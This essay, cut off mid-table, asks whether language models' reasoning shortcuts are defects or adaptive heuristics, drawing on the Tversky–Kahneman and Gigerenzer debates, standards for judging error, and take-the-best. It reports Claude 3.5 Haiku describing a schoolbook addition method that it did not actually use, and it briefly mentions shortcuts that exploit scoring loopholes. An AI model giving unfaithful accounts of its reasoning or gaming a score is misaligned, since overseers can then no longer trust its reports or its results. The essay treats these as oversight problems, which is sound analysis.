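# Are heuristic shortcuts in language model reasoning defects or adaptive strategies?

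## What reasoning shortcuts are and why people disagree about them

A reasoning shortcut in a language model is a rule of thumb that the model uses to reach an answer without following the full procedure for the problem. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use them for arithmetic, programming, and legal and medical questions, among other things, and in all of these a model can give a right answer for a poor reason. Researchers have found shortcuts in many models but disagree about how to interpret them. Some take a shortcut as a sign that the model only imitates reasoning. Others see it as a normal way for any system with limited time and computing power to save effort. Psychologists have had much the same disagreement about human shortcuts since the 1970s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

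### How models reason in writing

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces them one at a time. Before each token it runs through a fixed number of layers of calculation, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete without writing them out. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, explains that a chain of thought eases this limit because the written steps serve as an external memory that later steps can build on.

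A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They usually do this by reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and each success makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the reward in its simplest form:

$$R = \mathbb{I}[\hat{Y} = Y]$$

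Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's final answer and $Y$ the correct one, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The written steps appear nowhere in the formula. A model that works the problem through and a model that has hit on a reliable trick earn the same reward, so nothing in this kind of training weeds out a trick that works. Some developers reward more than the answer. The training of Alibaba's Qwen3 also penalised inconsistent reasoning, as Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) note in *Are More Tokens Rational?*

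### Heuristics, shortcuts and the last-digit rule

A heuristic is a rule that reaches an answer while ignoring some of the available information or skipping some of the computation. This definition is close to the one that the psychologists Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier give in *Heuristic decision making* (2011), where they add that how well such rules work is an empirical question. A shortcut is a heuristic that a model uses where a fuller procedure exists. Neither term implies that the rule is a defect or an adaptive strategy.

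A multiple-choice question offers four answers for 47 × 36: 1,692, 1,584, 1,745 and 1,890. The full procedure is to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other and add up the results. A solver in a hurry multiplies only the last digits, 7 × 6 = 42, and picks the only option that ends in 2, which is the correct answer, 1,692.

Luck has nothing to do with it. Write the two numbers as $10a + b$ and $10c + d$. Their product is

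$$100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd$$

and the first two terms always end in 0, so the last digit of the product is the last digit of $bd$. As long as the right answer is on the list and the options all end in different digits, the rule cannot fail. Now add 1,592 to the list. Two options end in 2, and the rule cannot choose between them. The solver has to guess or do more work.

Another shortcut would settle that case. Since 36 is a multiple of 9, the product must be one too, and the digits of any multiple of 9 add up to a multiple of 9. The digits of 1,692 add up to 18 and those of 1,592 to 17, so 1,592 cannot be the product. On the original list, though, 1,584 and 1,890 also pass this test. How well either rule works depends on which wrong options are on the list. Psychologists call this the environment of a strategy: the range of inputs it meets, how often each occurs, and how the cues it uses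 relate to the right answer.

Real models do arithmetic in similarly mixed ways. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, solves sums like 36 + 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, which had an entry for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and didn't mention the lookup table.

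### The quarrel about human heuristics

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, began the modern study of the subject in the 1950s by criticizing economists' assumption that people survey every option and choose the best. To play chess perfectly, he argued, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and everyday problems may be no easier. Simon proposed that people "satisfice", meaning that they go through the options only until one meets a threshold they set in advance. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways to make a decision method computable. One is to simplify the world until searching for the best answer is feasible, and the other is to keep more of the real world and accept "good enough decisions with reasonable costs of computation". Both give approximate answers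 to the real problem, even when the first solves its simplified version exactly.

In *Judgment under uncertainty*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) focused on the errors that shortcuts cause. They compared judging probability to judging distance. People take a sharply outlined object to be near. This is a reasonable rule because distant things do look hazier, but it makes people overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them on a clear day. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people also use a shortcut for probability, judging it by resemblance to a stereotype. When a neighbour describes a man as shy, tidy and fond of detail, people think he is likely to be a librarian, even though there are far more farmers than librarians.

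One of their experiments put a number on the error. Subjects read short descriptions of people and estimated how likely each was to be an engineer and not a lawyer. Some subjects had heard that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Whatever a description is worth as evidence, it is worth the same in both groups, so by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence) the odds should differ between them by a factor of

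$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.3/0.7} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^2 \approx 5.44$$

The two groups of subjects gave nearly the same answers. When the description contained nothing relevant, they put the chance at one half, whichever proportions they had heard. When they were given no description, they used the proportions correctly.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer became the best-known critic of this programme. Much of the argument concerned a puzzle in which people read a description of a woman called Linda that suggests she is a feminist. They then say which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although two things together cannot be more probable than either alone. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) objected that "probable" in ordinary English can also mean "plausible",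 and that readers who take it that way have made no mistake. He reported that the share of people giving the supposedly fallacious answer fell from about 85% to 20% or less when experimenters asked about frequencies. He also complained that the heuristics were too loosely specified to test, since they could explain opposite errors. Neglecting the proportions in a group was put down to judging by resemblance, and relying on them too heavily was put down to starting from that number and adjusting too little.

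Gigerenzer was replying to *On the reality of cognitive illusions* (1996), in which Tversky and Kahneman answered his earlier criticisms and argued that judgements of frequency also show large, systematic biases. He agreed that they can, but thought the useful work was predicting when they do. His school later wrote heuristics as exact procedures and tested them against statistical methods. Some heuristics, such as the single-cue rule take-the-best, have at times beaten those methods.

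The two camps disagree less than the tone of these exchanges suggests. The 1974 article calls heuristics "quite useful" in general. Both camps accept that heuristics are biased, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out, but they disagree about whether a bias is necessarily a sign of irrationality. Their disagreement depends on two questions: what an answer has to match to count as correct, and whether the information a heuristic discards would have improved the answer.

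### The same quarrel about language models

Writers on language models have taken up this dispute, often without its history. Pan and colleagues take the critical side, writing that models "frequently bypass genuine multi-step reasoning". Their main evidence comes from two-step questions, such as in which country a novel's author was born. A model that reasons through the question first identifies the author, and researchers can look for a trace of that name in its internal activity. On some questions they find no trace, and the model seems to jump straight from the novel to the country because its training has linked the two. In one experiment that Pan and colleagues review, removing these direct links cut performance by nearly a factor of three, and they conclude that much of the apparent ability is illusory. The finding concerns models that answer without first writing out any steps, so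 it does not automatically apply to reasoning models.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) also classifies human-like biases and heuristics as fundamental failures, but it defines failure by a model's responses. A model fails when what it writes departs from logic, relevance or fact, or when its good performance turns out to be unstable under small changes. A model using the last-digit rule on a list with distinct endings would pass that test until somebody added 1,592 to the list. Under Pan and colleagues' definition, it would already have skipped the reasoning. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) goes further than both papers, arguing that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit these models' computations at all.

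Hu and colleagues, by contrast, interpret changes of strategy as resource rationality, which means choosing the strategy with the best expected result after subtracting a penalty for the computation it needs. They gave models a list of candidate variables and a set of trial results, and asked which two variables determined the outcome. With few candidates, the models mostly tested one pair after another. With more, they tended to switch to going through the trials and eliminating the pairs that each result ruled out, even though nobody had trained them to save computation. They switched less, or hardly at all, when the hidden logical rule meant that each trial ruled out few pairs.

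The experiment is good evidence that models adjust how they work, but it bears only indirectly on shortcuts. Both strategies are complete procedures that use all the data, and the experimenters balanced the inputs so that no statistical shortcut would work.

Mukherjee and Chang (2024) found both defective and adaptive shortcuts in one system. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* distinguishes "instrumental" use of heuristics, which matches effort to the demands of the problem, from "mimetic" use, which a model has absorbed from human writing. When they gave a chatbot the Linda puzzle with only the name changed, it never committed the fallacy in 100 trials. On new puzzles with the same logic, about who had written a short paragraph, it committed the fallacy in 73% of trials in one version and 96% in another. Evidently it had recognised the famous puzzle without applying the principle behind it. In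 a separate game that called for repeated rounds of reasoning, the same kind of system calculated exhaustively while it could, then switched abruptly to simple rules when the load became too heavy. Mukherjee and Chang count the fallacy as mimetic and the switch as instrumental. The distinction remains useful, though the percentages come from chatbots of early 2024 and are no guide to current models.

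Another reply, made in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), is that people routinely solve problems with rules they have learned to use but never understood. The paper counts what language models do as reasoning of that sort, but concedes that reasoning without understanding remains brittle.

### What an overseer has to decide

Much of this disagreement is about what to call a shortcut. People who train, test or deploy models have a more practical problem, because the same shortcut can be harmless on some inputs and ruinous on others. Pan and colleagues describe research on arithmetic word problems in which some models treated the operations as if their order made no difference, which is true of 5 + 3 but not of 5 − 3. These models did well on problems that always followed the same template, but their performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the order of the statements.

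A shortcut is an efficient approximation if it serves the task's real goal well enough on the inputs that actually occur, given the effort it saves. It is a harmful fallacy if it fails that goal on inputs that matter, however much effort it saves. For example, the last-digit rule is an efficient approximation in a quiz whose options all end in different digits. But if wrong options often share the correct answer's last digit, a solver who relies on the rule and guesses among the remaining options is committing a harmful fallacy. Which label applies depends on the inputs and the purpose as well as the rule, so we can't tell by inspecting the rule alone.

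An overseer also can't solve this problem by always demanding more reasoning. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) contrasts two questions. A model asked for 47 × 83 does at least as well when it reasons at length as when it answers at once. But a model asked which of two identical patients should get the only ventilator may benefit from a few steps of reasoning and then, by the fifteenth, hold a less coherent position than it did at the third.

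Shortcuts therefore have to be judged case by case. The first step is to choose a standard, because a rule can break a law of probability and still do its job. The next is to check whether the task's inputs are of the kind on which simple rules do well. The overseer then has to find out which rule the model is using, since a correct answer seldom reveals it. After that, the overseer can measure how accuracy changes as the chain of thought gets longer, look for the point where more reasoning makes answers worse, and check whether the model spends more effort on the problems that need it. A shortcut that scores well may also be exploiting a loophole in the scoring, and the overseer has to be able to tell that from an efficient answer. Much of the evidence on these points is text that the model wrote about its own reasoning, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it does addition is reason enough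 to ask how far such text can be trusted. The last step is to decide whether to accept the shortcut, restrict it to the inputs where it works, or train it away.

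## Choosing the standard by which a shortcut counts as an error

Whether a model makes a mistake by skipping part of the work depends on the standard used to judge it. People who argue about shortcuts often use different standards without saying so. Four standards cover most of the literature: coherence, accuracy, net value and completed work.

### Four standards

Coherence means agreement with the rules of logic and probability. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) adopts this standard, calling an agent rational if it reasons by those rules. A major advantage of this standard is that we can apply it without an answer key. Suppose someone pays 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. We know that person will lose 10 cents without knowing whether it will rain. But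 a set of beliefs can be coherent and still false, and the standard doesn't account for the time and effort that reasoning takes. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to be fully coherent, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Accuracy is the share of right answers on the inputs that occur. If $P(x)$ is the frequency of input $x$, $y(x)$ its correct answer and $s(x)$ the answer that strategy $s$ gives, then

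$$A(s) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{I}[s(x) = y(x)]$$

This standard is usually closest to what users want, but it requires an answer key and some knowledge of $P(x)$, and it gives trivial and fatal errors the same weight.

Net value is the worth of the answers minus the cost of computing them. It is the standard behind resource rationality, and the best strategy by this standard is

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \sum_x P(x)\,\big[U(s(x), x) - c(s, x)\big]$$

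where $U$ is the value of giving that answer to that input and $c$ is what the computation costs. The same idea yields a stopping rule. Let $V$ be the value of a right answer, $\lambda$ the price of one more unit of reasoning and $p(n)$ the chance of being right after $n$ units. Another unit is worth buying as long as

$$V\,[p(n+1) - p(n)] > \lambda$$

If a right answer is worth $1 and a thousand tokens cost 1 cent, the next thousand tokens are worth buying only if they raise the chance of success by more than one percentage point. If the answer is worth $100, they need to raise it by only a little more than a hundredth of a point. This rule assumes that the gains shrink steadily. If a model makes no progress on a problem for five thousand tokens and then solves it, the rule would end the reasoning too soon. On other problems, the chance of success $p(n)$ falls as reasoning continues, so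 additional tokens would do harm even if they were free.

Economists have a looser version of this standard. As Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) explain in *Ecological rationality and economics*, an error isn't irrational under this version if the strategy behind it lies on the efficient frontier, meaning that no other feasible strategy is more accurate for the same effort. The formula is stricter because it requires the best point on the frontier for the chosen $V$ and $\lambda$.

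Whether the work was completed matters when the customer is paying for the work itself. An auditor who correctly guesses that the accounts are in order has not done an audit, and a proof with a false step is not a proof, even if its last line is true. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi graded reasoning separately from answers and found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, reached the right answer through faulty reasoning in 23.3% of its responses. On tasks that required calculation, the figure was 39%, compared with 20% for right answers with sound reasoning. Both groups would get full marks if only the answers were graded. But anyone who relied on the faulty steps would be misled, and the same reasoning may give a wrong answer on the next input. Most tasks don't need completed work, though, and requiring it for them only adds expense.

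### Three shortcuts and where the verdict flips

Another test case, besides the last-digit rule, is the habit of answering "switch" to anything that looks like the Monty Hall problem. In the classic puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which happens two times in three.

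Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, wrote a version in which "switch" is wrong. The doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular "golden" sheep that the host can't tell from the other. The host opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, at random if there are two, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. If the contestant's own door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the chance was one half, and if it hides the ordinary sheep, the chance was zero. By Bayes' rule,

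$$P(\text{golden sheep behind own door}) = \frac{\frac13 \cdot 1}{\frac13 \cdot 1 + \frac13 \cdot \frac12 + \frac13 \cdot 0} = \frac23$$

so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch".

The third shortcut is to answer "no interaction" whenever someone asks whether two drugs interact. *Cognitive bias in large language models*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, discusses a collection of medical texts in which 85.2% of the drug pairs are labeled "no interaction". A model that always gave this answer would score 85.2% on the collection without reading the texts.

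| Shortcut | Coherence | Accuracy | Net value | Completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the last digit, when all options end differently | Passes: the deduction is valid | Passes: always right | Passes | Fails |
| Answer "switch" to any Monty Hall puzzle | Fails: ignores how the host chose | Passes on the classic puzzle, fails on the altered one | Passes if altered versions are rare and the stakes low | Fails |
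| Answer "no interaction" for any two drugs | Fails when the text describes an interaction | Right for 85.2% of pairs, but misses every interaction | Fails if a miss costs far more than reading the text | Fails |

The last column contains only failures because a shortcut by definition leaves out work, so the question there is whether the task required that work. The drug rule shows how much the answer can depend on the weight given to an error. If reading the text reveals every interaction, reading is worthwhile once missing an interaction is about seven times as bad as having to read one text, and in medicine it is far worse than that.

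### Thorstad's defence of the models

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a study of how models look for security flaws in programs, says that existing research uniformly treats cognitive heuristics as failures. Thorstad's paper is an exception. It examines three cases and argues that many of the biases reported in language models disappear under a more suitable standard, as some human biases have.

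The first is the Wason selection task. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the solver must choose which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other". Only an ace without a two can break the rule, so the logically correct choice is the ace and the seven. Fewer than a tenth of people choose those cards, and the rest tend to turn the ace and the two.

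In 1994 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people treat the task as one about probability. On their account, people want to learn whether aces and twos go together at all, and they assume that both are rare. Suppose one card in ten has an ace, one in five has a two, and it is equally likely that every ace comes with a two or that aces and twos are unrelated. Turning over the ace then gives an expected 0.61 bits of information, compared with 0.15 for the two, 0.05 for the seven and 0.01 for the king. The seven is a poor choice because it almost certainly has no ace behind it in either case.

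In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave several versions of the task to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. It chose the logically correct pair about half the time at best and often less than a fifth of the time, and it leaned towards the card corresponding to the two. It could also follow the logical reading, since its choices shifted substantially that way after five rounds of training that rewarded them. Thorstad argues that anyone who accepts the probabilistic account for people should accept it for Chinchilla. This is a fair argument for treating models and people alike, but it doesn't show that Chinchilla weighed any probabilities. The rule also mentions the ace and the two, so a solver who merely matched words would pick them too. Testing whether the choices change when aces are common would help separate the two explanations.

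The second case concerns availability, the habit of judging things likely because they come easily to mind. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 on the drug texts, which have five possible labels, and then tested it on sentences in which "N/A" replaced every medical term. They reasoned that an unbiased model would use each label 20% of the time and counted any departure as bias. Thorstad replies that a model with no other information should fall back on what it has learned, which is that most drug pairs don't interact. The 20% figure is also arbitrary. Merging the four interaction labels into one would raise the "unbiased" share of negative answers from 20% to 50%, even though the drugs were the same.

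Thorstad is right about the standard, but the numbers fit the defence less well. The share of negative answers was about 46% after 10 training examples, 98% after 100, 60% after 1,000 and 72% after all 25,296. If the model were simply becoming more confident in the base rate, that share would not have fallen from 98% to 60%.

The third case is anchoring, in which an initial value pulls later estimates towards it. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt gave programming problems to two code-writing models, Codex and CodeGen. Before each problem they placed a function with the right name, up to eight correct lines and a plausible but wrong ending, such as printing a value instead of returning it. Accuracy fell, and the models' solutions included pieces of the wrong ending. Thorstad objects that the inserted code was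 relevant, since part of it came from the correct solution, and that the models had learned from prompts that were mostly helpful. Similarly, it is reasonable for buyers to offer more for a house with a higher listing price, because the price is informative. To prove a bias, Jones and Steinhardt would have to show that the models gave the code more weight than it deserved.

That defence holds only where the code in prompts is mostly sound. Programmers often paste in code because it is broken, and a model that copies the fault fails at the job. Avena and colleagues found errors that are even harder to excuse. They added a wrong opinion, introduced by the words "My take", to probability problems. Accuracy fell by 11% when the opinion was a bare answer and by 34% when it came with a faulty argument written by another model. A user's opinion is some evidence, but a model can work out the answers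 to these problems, and once it has, the opinion should carry no weight.

Thorstad (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, accepts that framing effects in models are real and undesirable. The standard example is a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When Tversky and Kahneman described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain programme, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, found the same pattern in language models. The defence that worked for listing prices is hard to apply here, because both descriptions refer to the same outcomes. The current version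 of the paper drops the discussion and lists framing among the allegations that still need assessment.

Even on framing tasks, a model can meet a standard in one respect and miss it in another. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, a preprint about choices between sooner and later rewards, reports that models' patience shifts with the wording, as people's does. But the models, unlike people, discount delayed rewards exponentially, the only pattern that keeps a plan consistent as time passes.

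### What the bias measurements count

Thorstad argues in part that if very different minds show the same apparent bias, it may be a sensible response to the problem. However, models learn from human writing, so a bias they share with people is weak evidence for this, and early tests found less resemblance than the argument needs. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models twelve classic tasks, ten times each. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of its responses, but another 44% were wrong in other ways, such as bad arithmetic or muddled logic. These models and their scores are long obsolete, but Thorstad's strategies still can't defend an error in multiplication.

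An unfamiliar method is not in itself a defect. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière warn against dismissing a model's strategy as incompetent just because people would approach the task differently.

Larger studies since then do find human-like biases, but some of what they count wouldn't be an error by any of the four standards. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.8 million responses from 45 models and reported that between 17.8% and 57.3% of a model's responses were consistent with a bias. It scored bias independently of whether the answer was correct. In one item the model had to say who was more likely to be a photographer, the casually dressed and tattooed Benjamin or the formally dressed James. "Benjamin" counted as biased and "either" as unbiased. But if photographers dress casually even slightly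 more often than other people, Benjamin is the better guess by Bayes' rule. The paper also counts it as bias to prefer a sure 100 coins to a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50, which is worth 150 on average. But disliking risk breaks no rule of probability. A player who owns 60 coins and values money logarithmically, a textbook assumption, should take the sure 100.

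Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, use a tighter definition, counting only systematic, reproducible deviations from correct answers on tasks with computable answers. When they altered the models' internal activity to suppress the biases, biased responses fell by 26% to 32%, but one model lost up to 19 percentage points on tests of other abilities. A lower bias score therefore doesn't guarantee a better model, which supports Thorstad's advice to look at accuracy, speed and robustness as well.

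The classic tests are no longer very informative, because a model can score well on famous puzzles by recognising them and recalling the answers. Avena and colleagues report that models current in spring 2026 no longer made the familiar errors on these tests. The models averaged 0.96 on 50 standard probability exercises but 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems, most of which were no harder mathematically. The best model scored 0.84 on the counterintuitive problems. Disguising a famous puzzle while keeping its structure lowered accuracy by over 20% on average.

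### Whether inconsistency can be vindicated

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also found that the same model gave different answers to the same question, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which doesn't fit Thorstad's argument either. Definitions that require a reproducible deviation, such as the one in *CogBias*, exclude this kind of failure.

There is a defence for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that preferences that conflict at different times are no proof of irrationality, because people change their minds. But a model that gets the same prompt in a fresh conversation has learned nothing in between. If the question has one right answer, the variation also costs accuracy. Say a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, and these probabilities match each answer's real chance of being right. Then it is right with probability

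$$\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i p_i$$

and the right-hand side is what it would achieve by always giving its likeliest answer. With two answers at 70% and 30%, that is 58% against 70%.

Variation has legitimate uses. Two restaurant recommendations can be equally good, and a poker player has to be unpredictable. A developer may also sample many answers and keep the most common one, but the final answer should then vary less than the samples. It can be reasonable to leave some inconsistency in place when the drawbacks of removing it outweigh the benefits, but it is still a fault, and the wrong answers still count as errors.

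A related fault is sensitivity to order. When Huang and colleagues asked three models to choose between two options, the choice depended on which came first in 30%, 56% or 66% of cases, depending on the model. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that such effects are unavoidable in models that read from left to right, because each word can influence only what comes after it. They call the resulting biases "resource-rational". Removing the effect exactly requires averaging over all $n!$ orders of $n$ inputs, but averaging over $k$ random orders leaves an error of at most about $0.5/\sqrt{k}$.

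The theorem on order is too weak to support the conclusion. It proves only that order makes some difference for at least one input, and that difference could be minute. Two options also have just two orders, so anyone comparing two products can remove the effect completely by asking twice. Since the fix takes only one extra query, the order effect is hard to defend as a way to save computation.

### Whether a free choice of standard excuses everything

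*Bias by Necessity* illustrates the main objection to this approach, which is that with four standards to choose from, a determined defender can probably find one that any given answer meets. The defender can excuse an incoherent answer because it was accurate on typical inputs, or an inaccurate one because it took little computation. Kahneman complained in 1981 that defenders of human rationality recognised only two kinds of error, "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Others compared them to Voltaire's Doctor Pangloss, who believed that this is the best of all possible worlds.

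The usual reply is that researchers must set the standard before anyone sees the results. Those who study ecological rationality already follow a similar rule when they compare heuristics with statistical models. According to Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, they judge each method by how well it predicts data that weren't used to fit it, and they don't refit it afterward.

This test gives different results for Thorstad's three cases. Oaksford and Chater published their account of the card task 28 years before anyone tested Chinchilla on it, so they did not invent the account to excuse the model. The defence of Codex and CodeGen, that they copied the inserted code because they presumed it was helpful, came after the results. It predicts that the models will copy less of the code when the prompt says that it comes from a failed attempt, but it remains a hypothesis until someone runs that experiment.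 The defence in the drug case predicts that a model trained on texts in which most pairs interact will lean the other way.

The standard has to be fixed early, and it has to come from the purpose of the task. Lin and Ng chose their 20% benchmark independently of GPT-3's answers, but it was still the wrong benchmark. An overseer therefore needs to write down beforehand which inputs matter, how much a right answer helps, how much a wrong one harms, how much saving computation matters, and whether anyone needs the work itself. An overseer who has written "accuracy on next month's quizzes" can't later excuse a last-digit shortcut because it saves computation, when those quizzes turn out to have options with matching last digits. If the standard proves mistaken, the overseer can change it, but then has to test the model again on fresh inputs.

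## Checking whether the task is one where simple rules do well

An overseer who has chosen accuracy as the standard still needs some idea of whether a simple rule can meet it. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found tasks on which a rule that ignores information is more accurate than one that uses it, which they call a less-is-more effect. This contradicts the usual assumption of an accuracy-effort trade-off, in which ignoring information reduces effort but lowers accuracy. The effect would persist even with unlimited computation. It appears only in some environments, so the overseer needs to know what causes it.

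### Take-the-best and tallying

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the fast and frugal way*, introduced a rule called take-the-best. It decides which of two things scores higher on some quantity, such as which of two cities has more residents. It relies on cues, which are yes-or-no facts such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top division. The rule has three parts:

- **Search:** look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
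- **Stopping:** stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
- **Decision:** choose the city that this cue favours.

The validity of a cue is

$$v = \frac{R}{R + W}$$

where $R$ is the number of past pairs in which the cue pointed to the right answer and $W$ the number in which it pointed to the wrong one. Pairs on which the cue makes no distinction don't count. If a cue separated five past pairs and was right about four of them, its validity is 0.8.

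Tallying instead uses every cue but gives them all the same weight, and picks the city that more cues favour. Researchers usually compare both rules with multiple regression, the standard statistical method. Regression gives each cue the weight that best fits the past data, allowing for overlap between cues.

Here is an invented pair of cities on which the two simple rules disagree:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
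|---|---|---|---|
| Top-division soccer team | 0.90 | yes | no |
| University | 0.75 | no | yes |
| State capital | 0.70 | no | yes |

Take-the-best stops at the soccer team and chooses A. Tallying counts two cues to one and chooses B.

If the cues make their mistakes independently, a cue with validity $v$ multiplies the odds in favour of its city by $v/(1-v)$, which is 9 for the soccer team, 3 for the university and 7/3 for the capital. The odds are then 9 for A against $3 \times 7/3 = 7$ for B, so A is the larger city with a probability of 9/16, or 56%. If the soccer cue had a validity of only 0.8, its odds would fall to 4, and B would be the better choice with a probability of 7/11, or 64%. But if state capitals were also the only cities with universities, the university and capital cues would count the same fact twice. Counted once, with a validity of 0.75, that fact gives B odds of 3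 against A's 4, so A would again be the better choice.

This example treats the validities as known. In practice people have to estimate them from past cases, often very few, and the most surprising results come from this estimation.

### The comparison on 20 data sets

In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported that tallying, which gives every cue equal weight, predicted almost as well as regression and sometimes better. But the early studies tested only regression on fresh data, not tallying. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a fairer comparison that Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran in 1999 on 20 data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook. The tasks had between 3 and 18 cues and included judging which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, which of two houses cost more and which of two mammals slept longer.

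The contest used cross-validation. A program splits the objects at random into two halves, lets each method learn from one half and scores its predictions on the other. It repeats this with new splits so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky split. Whitmore (formerly Czerlinski) reports in *Reproducing Results* (2021) that the original study used 10,000 splits.

Regression fit the data it had learned from best but was the least accurate on new data. Take-the-best had the highest average accuracy on new data, followed by tallying. Take-the-best also looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for tallying and regression. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the outcome beforehand, nobody expected take-the-best to win, and experienced decision theorists typically expected it to trail regression by 5 to 10 percentage points.

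The margin can be very small on a single data set. Whitmore reran the contest on 83 German cities with nine cues, using 200 splits:

| Method | Accuracy on the half it learned from | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 75.2% | 70.8% |
| Take-the-best | 74.9% | 71.0% |
| Tallying | 73.6% | 70.2% |

A lead of 0.2 points is no reason to prefer take-the-best for its accuracy. It is more impressive that take-the-best matched regression while ignoring most of the information. The gap can be clearer on other tasks. *Comparing the performance of simple heuristics using the Heuristica R package*, a guide to the software Whitmore used, reports that both simple rules outperformed regression in predicting school dropout, a task with twice as many cues.

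The original simulations gave the simple rules an advantage by splitting each continuous measurement at its median, so that a house's living space became either "large" or "small". This discarded detail that regression could have used, but take-the-best loses little without it.

### Why ignoring information can raise accuracy

In *Fast and frugal forecasting*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009) fitted curves of increasing flexibility to New York's daily temperatures in 2004. A degree-25 polynomial missed the actual temperatures by 4.3°F on average, and a simpler degree-4 polynomial missed by 5.1°F. When they used the same curves to predict 2005, the degree-4 curve did best, and the errors grew as the curves became more flexible. The more flexible curves did worse because of overfitting: they had captured the cold snaps and warm weeks of 2004, which didn't come back on the same dates.

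The general explanation divides the error of a prediction into three parts. Let $h$ be the true underlying value and $y$ the value someone actually observes, which differs from $h$ by random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat{y}$ be the prediction a method makes after learning from one sample, and $\bar{y}$ its average prediction over all the samples of that size it might have received. Then

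$$E\big[(y - \hat{y})^2\big] = \underbrace{(\bar{y} - h)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat{y} - \bar{y})^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over samples, usually because the method can't represent the true pattern. This is a narrower meaning than in "heuristics and biases". Variance is the error that comes from reacting to chance features of one sample. Noise is the error that no method can remove. For numerical predictions, the expected squared error is exactly the sum of squared bias, variance and noise. In right-or-wrong choices the parts combine less neatly, but there is still a tension between bias and variance.

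A method that ignores information usually has more bias and less variance, so it predicts better only when the drop in variance outweighs the added bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton made up a temperature curve that was a degree-3 polynomial and drew 30 noisy readings from it. A degree-2 polynomial fitted to those readings made better predictions than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can match the true curve.

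An extreme case is the 1/N rule for investing, which divides the money equally among N funds. It doesn't use past prices, so it has no variance from estimation. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a test that compared it with 14 optimizing models on seven investment problems, with each model fitted to ten years of stock data. The 1/N rule ranked first of the 15 on one measure of returns and fifth on a risk-adjusted one, and none of the models consistently earned more.

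Sample size matters because variance shrinks with more examples but bias does not. Suppose that after $n$ examples a full model has an expected error of $1 + 60/n$ and a simple rule has an expected error of $3 + 10/n$. Noise contributes 1 to both errors, the simple rule's squared bias adds 2, and the terms with $n$ are variance.

| Examples ($n$) | Full model | Simple rule |
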